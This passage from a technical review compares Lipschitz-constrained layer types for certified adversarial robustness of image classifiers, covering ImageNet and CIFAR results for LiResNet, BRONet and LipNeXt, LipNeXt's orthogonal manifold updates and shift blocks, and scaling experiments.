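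Augmentation makes the training set much harder to fit. When Prach and Lampert kept only the first 16 principal components, certified training accuracy was 97 percent without augmentation and 64 percent with crops, flips and blanked-out patches. Strong augmentation could make a network appear to underfit even when it has enough capacity for the original images. How much each kind of augmentation adds to certified test accuracy remains unclear, because none of these comparisons varies the augmentation for several layer types.

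### Does extra data change the order of layers?

No controlled experiment answers this question. Answering it would require training the same network with each layer type, once with generated images and once without.

When trained with real images, GloRo has 0.8 points higher certified accuracy than LOT on CIFAR-10, but with generated images LOT is 0.9 points ahead. On CIFAR-100, GloRo leads in both cases, by 3.5 points with real images and 2.3 with generated ones. However, the networks differ in architecture and number of epochs, and each result comes from a single run. Altstidl and colleagues warn that a different random seed or learning-rate schedule can change certified accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point, about the size of either lead on CIFAR-10.

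Hu and colleagues compared layer types under otherwise equal conditions, but they used generated images in every run and varied only the dense layers at the end of their LiResNet. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 78.1 percent with both the Cholesky method and the matrix exponential, 77.2 with Cayley, 77.0 with GloRo's regularization, 76.1 with Sandwich, 75.6 with a corrected version of SLL and 75.4 with AOL. Cayley ranked above SLL and AOL here, although it came last in the equal-budget experiment. The generated images may not explain this change, because Cayley's heavy computation at every spatial frequency is not needed in dense layers.

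Lai and colleagues compared convolutional layers in a LiResNet, again with generated images and the same loss for every layer type. The networks also differed in depth, because memory limits required fewer backbone layers for the Fourier-based methods other than BRO.

Generated images would probably not help all layers equally. The results of Altstidl and colleagues suggest that layers whose networks overfit most would gain the most. A layer's speed could also matter more. In the equal-budget experiment, SOC-M gained almost nothing on CIFAR-10 from training for 24 hours instead of 10, perhaps because there was little more to learn from 50,000 images. If generated images made long training worthwhile, as they did for LOT, a fast layer such as CPL would benefit more from the extra epochs it completes in the same time.

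## Results on ImageNet

The full ImageNet dataset has about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) presented LiResNet, the first network with a deterministic certificate at this scale. LiResNet certifies the whole validation set in less than a minute. Randomized smoothing takes many evaluations per image, so papers on it usually test only about 500 of these images. They do, however, report higher certified accuracy at the same radius.

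### Why ImageNet is hard for these layers

ImageNet networks usually take 224×224-pixel images, which have 49 times as many pixels as CIFAR images. SOC repeats its convolution over the whole image, and Cayley, LOT and BRO need a matrix for every spatial frequency. Hu and colleagues see no theoretical obstacle to training other layers on ImageNet, but found that Cayley, BCOP and SOC do not easily fit into memory at this image size.

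LiResNet avoids most of the problem by shrinking the image in its first layer. This layer cuts the image into 14×14-pixel patches and multiplies each by a matrix, which leaves a 16×16 grid, the same size as in LiResNet's CIFAR networks. A patch contains 14 · 14 · 3 = 588 values and the network has 588 channels, so the first layer doesn't have to discard any information.

Even on this small grid, the number of channels makes some layer types need too much memory. By the earlier formula, LOT's ten Newton rounds would need about 14 GB per layer, or 170 GB for LiResNet's twelve blocks. SOC's repeated convolutions would need only about 5 GB for twelve layers with 128 images per GPU. Memory doesn't rule out SOC in a network that starts with patches, but nobody in this line of work has published results for that combination.

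Having many classes also makes certification harder. Hu and colleagues trained LiResNet for radius 1 on subsets of 100 to 1,000 ImageNet classes. Going from 100 classes to 1,000 lowered the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network by about 10 percent, but lowered the robust network's clean and certified accuracy by about 30 percent. With more classes, an image is more likely to have a close neighbour from another class, which limits both images' certified radii. Some ImageNet images also show several objects or have wrong labels, so a wide gap between one class's score and the rest may not be appropriate.

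Having many classes also makes training less efficient. In the first 100 epochs on Tiny ImageNet, the strongest rival class changed from one epoch to the next for more than 30 percent of the images, compared with about 10 percent on CIFAR-10. A loss that penalizes only the strongest rival can therefore undo its own progress, so LiResNet uses EMMA, which penalizes all rivals at once.

As on Imagenette, the usual radius of 36/255 is less demanding than on CIFAR because the images are larger. An evenly spread perturbation must have length 1, the usual radius for randomized smoothing, to change each value of a 224×224 image as much as one of length 36/255 changes each value of a CIFAR image.

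### Published scores

The table lists the main results in percent, with a dash for missing figures. The Cholesky LiResNet is the version with dense orthogonal layers, and Lai and colleagues report its results at all three radii. LipNeXt, the newest network, is from the 2026 paper *LipNeXt* by Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, who also measured the training times on a machine with eight H100 GPUs.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Generated images | Minutes per epoch | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
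|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 86 | none | 5.3 | 45.6 | 35.0 | – | – |
| Cholesky LiResNet, original | 83 | 2 million | – | 49.0 | 38.3 | – | – |
| Cholesky LiResNet, later runs | 98 | none | – | 47.3 | 35.3 | 25.1 | 16.9 |
| Cholesky LiResNet, later runs | 98 | 2 million | – | 50.9 | 38.4 | 27.6 | 18.9 |
| BRONet | 86 | none | 10.5 | 49.3 | 37.6 | 27.9 | 19.6 |
| BRONet | 86 | 2 million | – | 52.3 | 40.7 | 30.3 | 21.6 |
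| LipNeXt | 1,000 | none | 8.9 | 55.9 | 40.3 | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 2,000 | none | 17.8 | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

LiResNet takes 224×224-pixel images as input, and the later networks build on its general layout. Its parameter count is uncertain because the LipNeXt paper gives 51 million instead of 86 million.

LiResNet trained for 400 epochs on eight A100 GPUs. At the speeds in the table, 400 epochs on the H100 machine would take 35 hours for LiResNet, 70 for BRONet, 59 for the smaller LipNeXt and 119 for the larger one. The LipNeXt paper doesn't state how many epochs its ImageNet networks trained for, so their training times may differ from these estimates. The tutorial by Brau and colleagues covers LipNeXt but no later ImageNet result.

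### What each change added before LipNeXt

Lai and colleagues changed the loss, the pooling and the convolutional layer of the Cholesky LiResNet one after another, which produced BRONet. The next table gives the effects of these changes in percentage points, and differences calculated from the table above.

| Change | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense orthogonal layers added to LiResNet | +1.7 | +0.3 | – | – |
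| Generated images, Cholesky LiResNet | +3.6 | +3.1 | +2.5 | +2.0 |
| Generated images, BRONet | +3.0 | +3.1 | +2.4 | +2.0 |
| Logit annealing loss | +0.5 | +1.3 | +1.6 | +1.8 |
| Norm-based pooling instead of learned downsampling | +1.0 | +0.5 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| BRO instead of regularized convolutions | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.1 | +0.8 |

The last row is the only direct comparison of layers on the full ImageNet in these papers. BRO adds less accuracy than the new loss at every certified radius, and much less than the generated images. A score near 37 percent on 50,000 images has a standard error of only about 0.2 points, but variation between training runs could still explain a gain of half a point. The experiment compares BRO only with GloRo's regularized convolutions, so it doesn't show whether BRO is better than SOC or CPL on ImageNet.

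The Cholesky LiResNet originally scored 3.3 points higher than LiResNet, and Hu and colleagues attributed the gain to both the improved model and the generated images. The later runs without generated images suggest that the images account for nearly all of it. This estimate is less certain than the others because it compares figures from different papers, whose training settings may differ.

The LiResNet paper left out generated images on ImageNet because earlier work on empirical robustness had found diminishing returns there. Adding them later brought gains of about 3 points, which shows that they were worth using. Both networks gained the same amount at 36/255, so there is no sign that the extra data favoured one layer.

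Hu and colleagues kept GloRo's regularization for the Cholesky LiResNet's convolutions, because orthogonalizing them would require Fourier transforms of the feature maps, which take a lot of computation in large networks.

### How LipNeXt keeps its matrices orthogonal

The orthogonal layers described so far compute their weights from free parameters at every training step. LipNeXt instead stores orthogonal matrices and updates each one by multiplying it by another orthogonal matrix.

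Let $X$ be an orthogonal matrix and $G$ the gradient of the loss with respect to it. An ordinary step, $X - \eta G$, would generally make $X$ non-orthogonal. LipNeXt takes the skew-symmetric part of $X^\top G$, scales it with the learning rate and the running averages of the Adam optimizer, and calls the result $\Delta$. The update is

$$X \leftarrow X\exp(\Delta).$$

As in SOC, the exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal, so the new $X$ is orthogonal too. (The pseudocode in the paper omits the skew-symmetric step, but the formula in the text includes it.) SOC has to exponentiate the whole parameter, whereas LipNeXt exponentiates only the change made in one step. With learning rates around 0.001 this change is small, and a few terms of the series are enough:

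$$\exp(\Delta) \approx I + \Delta + \tfrac12\Delta^2 \quad \text{if } \|\Delta\|_F < 0.05.$$

LipNeXt adds a third-order term for norms up to 0.25 and a fourth-order term for norms up to 1, and computes the exact exponential for larger norms. An update with the truncated series needs at most five additional matrix multiplications. By the earlier operation counts, LOT would need 4 · 16² · 10 = 10,240 such multiplications per layer on a 16×16 grid, and Cayley would need about 256.

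The shortened series is not exactly orthogonal. Multiplying $I + \Delta + \tfrac12\Delta^2$ by its transpose gives $I + \tfrac14\Delta^4$, so each update stretches some directions by at most about two parts in ten million. To prevent these errors from accumulating, LipNeXt computes the singular value decomposition $X = U\Sigma V^\top$ once per epoch and replaces $X$ with $UV^\top$, the nearest orthogonal matrix.

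LipNeXt also adapts Lookahead, a method that stabilizes training by regularly averaging the current weights with those from $K$ steps earlier. The average of two orthogonal matrices is usually not orthogonal, so LipNeXt instead returns to the earlier matrix and applies half the sum of the updates made since then.

### Shifts in place of convolutions

According to Brau and colleagues, no comparable update is known for convolution kernels. Attention, which transformers use to combine information from different positions, has no Lipschitz bound. The Lipschitz versions tested in the LiResNet paper reached at most 63.3 percent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, about three points below LiResNet. LipNeXt uses shifts instead. One block computes

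$$Z = \sigma\big(M R^\top S(R(X+p)) + b\big),$$

where $X$ is now the feature map and $R$ and $M$ are orthogonal matrices that mix the channels at each position. The learned values $p$ tell the network where in the image it is. The shift $S$ moves four groups of channels by one position, each in a different direction, and leaves the other channels in place. Each group usually contains a sixteenth of the channels. Values that leave the grid on one side re-enter on the other, so the shift only rearranges numbers and preserves all lengths.

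Hu and colleagues describe this design as convolution-free, but $R^\top S R$ is mathematically an orthogonal convolution. Let $E_i$ select the channels of group $i$ and let $P_i = R^\top E_i R$, which is a projection. With $S_i$ as the shift of group $i$, and $i=0$ for the channels that stay in place,

$$R^\top S(RX) = P_0X + \sum_{i=1}^4 P_i\,S_i(X), \qquad \sum_{i=0}^4 P_i = I.$$

BCOP's two-pixel piece $[P \;\; I-P]$ is the same construction with two groups. LipNeXt avoids BCOP's repeated orthogonalization and doesn't need to assemble a kernel.

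To justify the shifts, Hu and colleagues state that a convolution that treats each channel separately preserves lengths only if its kernel has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Their proof has a gap, because it derives an inequality and then assumes equality. The claim is still true for kernels up to about half as wide as the image, which includes all practical cases here. It fails for kernels as wide as the image. For example, on a ring of three pixels, the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserves lengths. The gap doesn't affect LipNeXt's guarantee, because shifts preserve lengths whether or not the claim holds.

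The activation $\sigma$ takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. After the last block, the network computes the Euclidean norm of each channel over all positions and passes these norms to the classifier. Training uses the EMMA loss.

### Training speed and low precision

The smaller LipNeXt has about twelve times as many parameters as BRONet, but its epochs are 15 percent shorter. They take 1.7 times as long as LiResNet's. If LipNeXt keeps the 16×16 grid, its blocks need about 275 billion multiply-adds per image, 29 times LiResNet's 9.6 billion, so it uses the hardware far more efficiently.

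One reason is that nearly all its computation is large matrix multiplications, which GPUs do well. It also trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. LiResNet sometimes overflowed in this format on ImageNet, so Hu and colleagues trained it with 32-bit numbers. BRONet's Fourier transforms require complex numbers, and common software has no equally compact format for them. The comparison therefore measures complete training systems on one type of hardware, not how fast the three layers would be at equal size and precision.

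Low precision also makes the certificates less reliable, since rounding to bfloat16 can change a number by up to 0.4 percent. The 32 blocks apply 96 orthogonal factors, counting $R$, $R^\top$ and $M$ separately. If each stretched some inputs by 0.1 percent, the network's Lipschitz constant could be as high as $1.001^{96} \approx 1.10$, and the provable radii would shrink by 9 percent. The LipNeXt paper gives no measured spectral norms for the trained matrices, so the size of this error is unknown.

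### LipNeXt's ablations and CIFAR results

Hu and colleagues tested the parts of LipNeXt on CIFAR with 32 blocks and 2,048 channels. The table gives certified accuracy at 36/255 in percent.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete LipNeXt | 73.2 | 44.1 |
| Without the orthogonalization after each epoch | 72.3 | 43.3 |
| Without Lookahead | 72.4 | 43.5 |
| Without shifts | 53.6 | 32.0 |
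| All channels shifted | 67.4 | 39.1 |
| Without position values | 72.1 | 43.2 |
| Zeros at the edges instead of wrap-around | 72.6 | 43.7 |
| MaxMin | 72.7 | 43.5 |
| Absolute value on half the channels | 72.9 | 43.8 |
| Absolute value on all channels | 72.5 | 43.2 |

The shifts are essential, because without them the blocks cannot combine information from different positions. Shifting every channel is also harmful, perhaps because the network then loses information about where features were. All other changes lower the score by about a point or less. MaxMin and the absolute value on half the channels are equivalent up to a rotation, but their scores differ by 0.2 to 0.3 points, so differences of that size may not be meaningful.

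None of these tests keeps the LipNeXt architecture but replaces the manifold updates with Cayley or Cholesky. This test would be practical because the shifts leave only ordinary square matrices to orthogonalize, with no Fourier transform. A LipNeXt block takes less compute than BRONet's convolutions, perhaps mainly because of the shifts rather than the new optimizer.

The next table compares LipNeXt with BRONet on CIFAR, again in percent.

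| Network | Parameters (millions) | Generated images | CIFAR-10, 36/255 | CIFAR-10, 108/255 | CIFAR-100, 36/255 | CIFAR-100, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 | no | 70.6 | 42.5 | 40.2 | 20.3 |
| LipNeXt | 64 | no | 71.2 | 45.9 | 41.3 | 21.8 |
| LipNeXt | 256 | no | 73.2 | 43.3 | 44.1 | 22.2 |
| BRONet | 68 | yes | 78.3 | 54.5 | 49.1 | 27.2 |
| LipNeXt | 256 | yes | 79.2 | 54.9 | 51.2 | 27.5 |
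| LipNeXt | 512 | yes | 81.7 | 55.8 | 55.2 | 28.3 |

At nearly equal size, LipNeXt leads by about one point or less at 36/255 and by 1.5 to 3.4 points at 108/255. The two networks also use different losses. Without generated images, quadrupling LipNeXt's size lowers its CIFAR-10 score at 108/255 by 2.6 points. Hu and colleagues found that even larger networks gained clean accuracy but lost certified accuracy. They attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset, so they added generated images.

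The 55.2 percent on CIFAR-100 looks inconsistent with the other results. That network's accuracy falls 8.4 points from clean accuracy to 36/255 and another 16.0 points from 36/255 to 72/255, whereas every other network in the comparison loses between 10 and 13 points at each step. The figure may be a misprint or come from a separately trained network.

### Growth to billions of parameters

Hu and colleagues tested how network size affects certified accuracy on a random subset of 400 ImageNet classes, using networks trained for radius 1. They added channels to a network with 32 blocks or added blocks to one with 2,048 channels. The table lists the certified accuracies, in percent, by approximate number of parameters.

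| Parameters | More channels | More blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 64 million | 22.9 | 22.4 |
| 128 million | 24.5 | 24.7 |
| 256 million | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| 512 million | 28.2 | 26.9 |
| 1 billion | 30.0 | 26.8 |

Every doubling through additional channels adds 1.6 to 2.0 points, with no sign of levelling off. Adding blocks stops helping beyond 64 blocks. The last figure in that column is doubtful, because another table in the paper gives 28.9 percent for what appears to be the same network, with 128 blocks and 2,048 channels. That second table compares networks with one billion parameters, and the best of them has 32 blocks.

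On all 1,000 classes, the billion-parameter network's certified accuracy at radius 1 falls from 30.0 to 21.1 percent, so a large number of classes is still difficult even for a network this large. The next table gives the results for networks trained specifically for this radius.

| Network | Clean | Certified at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| LipNeXt, 1 billion parameters | 40.2 | 21.1 |
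| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 41.0 | 22.4 |

Hu and colleagues report a gain of up to 8 points, which is the difference between the first and last rows. The networks in those rows differ in size by a factor of at least 20. On the 400 classes, increasing LipNeXt from 64 million to one billion parameters added 7.1 points. If the effect is similar on the full dataset, a 64-million-parameter LipNeXt would reach about 14 percent certified accuracy at radius 1, the same as LiResNet. The difference in size could therefore explain most of the gain.

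LipNeXt trained with radii up to 1.5 times the test radius, while LiResNet's standard schedule goes up to twice the test radius. If LiResNet also used this schedule for radius 1, the more demanding target may be another reason for its very low clean accuracy.

The billion-parameter LipNeXt has 2.7 points higher certified accuracy at 36/255 than BRONet when both train without generated images. With generated images, BRONet is slightly better than this LipNeXt and 0.5 points behind the two-billion-parameter version. Adding two million generated images therefore helped BRONet about as much as the combination of LipNeXt's architecture and a twelve times larger model. Nobody has published an ImageNet result for LipNeXt trained with generated images.

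LipNeXt's main contribution is making it practical and useful to train larger models. LiResNet gained only 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 when Hu and colleagues increased it from 6 to 36 blocks, and nothing between 30 and 36. But CIFAR-10 is small, and no billion-parameter LiResNet or BRONet on ImageNet exists for comparison, so other layers might also benefit from training at that scale.

### What Tiny ImageNet and Imagenette can stand in for

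Imagenette has large images but only ten classes, so it is useful for testing whether a layer can handle high resolution. It is a poor test of how a layer handles narrow gaps between class scores, since certified accuracies on it are close to the clean ones. Tiny ImageNet tests this better because it has 200 classes, but its images are only 64×64 pixels. In the equal-budget experiment, LOT did best on Tiny ImageNet and CPL did best on Imagenette, so neither result predicts which layer would do best on ImageNet.

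Complete networks rank in the same order on Tiny ImageNet as on ImageNet. At a radius of 36/255, the LipNeXt paper lists certified accuracies of 26.2 percent for the Cholesky LiResNet trained without generated images, 29.0 percent for BRONet and 35.0 percent for a LipNeXt with 256 million parameters. The first two networks score lower than on ImageNet, even though Tiny ImageNet has fewer classes. However, it has far fewer training images, and a perturbation of the same length changes each value 3.5 times as much as on ImageNet.

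BRONet's lead on Tiny ImageNet may reflect a weakly trained baseline, though. The original LiResNet scored 30.6 percent there without generated images, more than both its successor and BRONet in this comparison. On ImageNet, however, the baseline's 35.3 percent is close to the 35.0 percent originally published for LiResNet.
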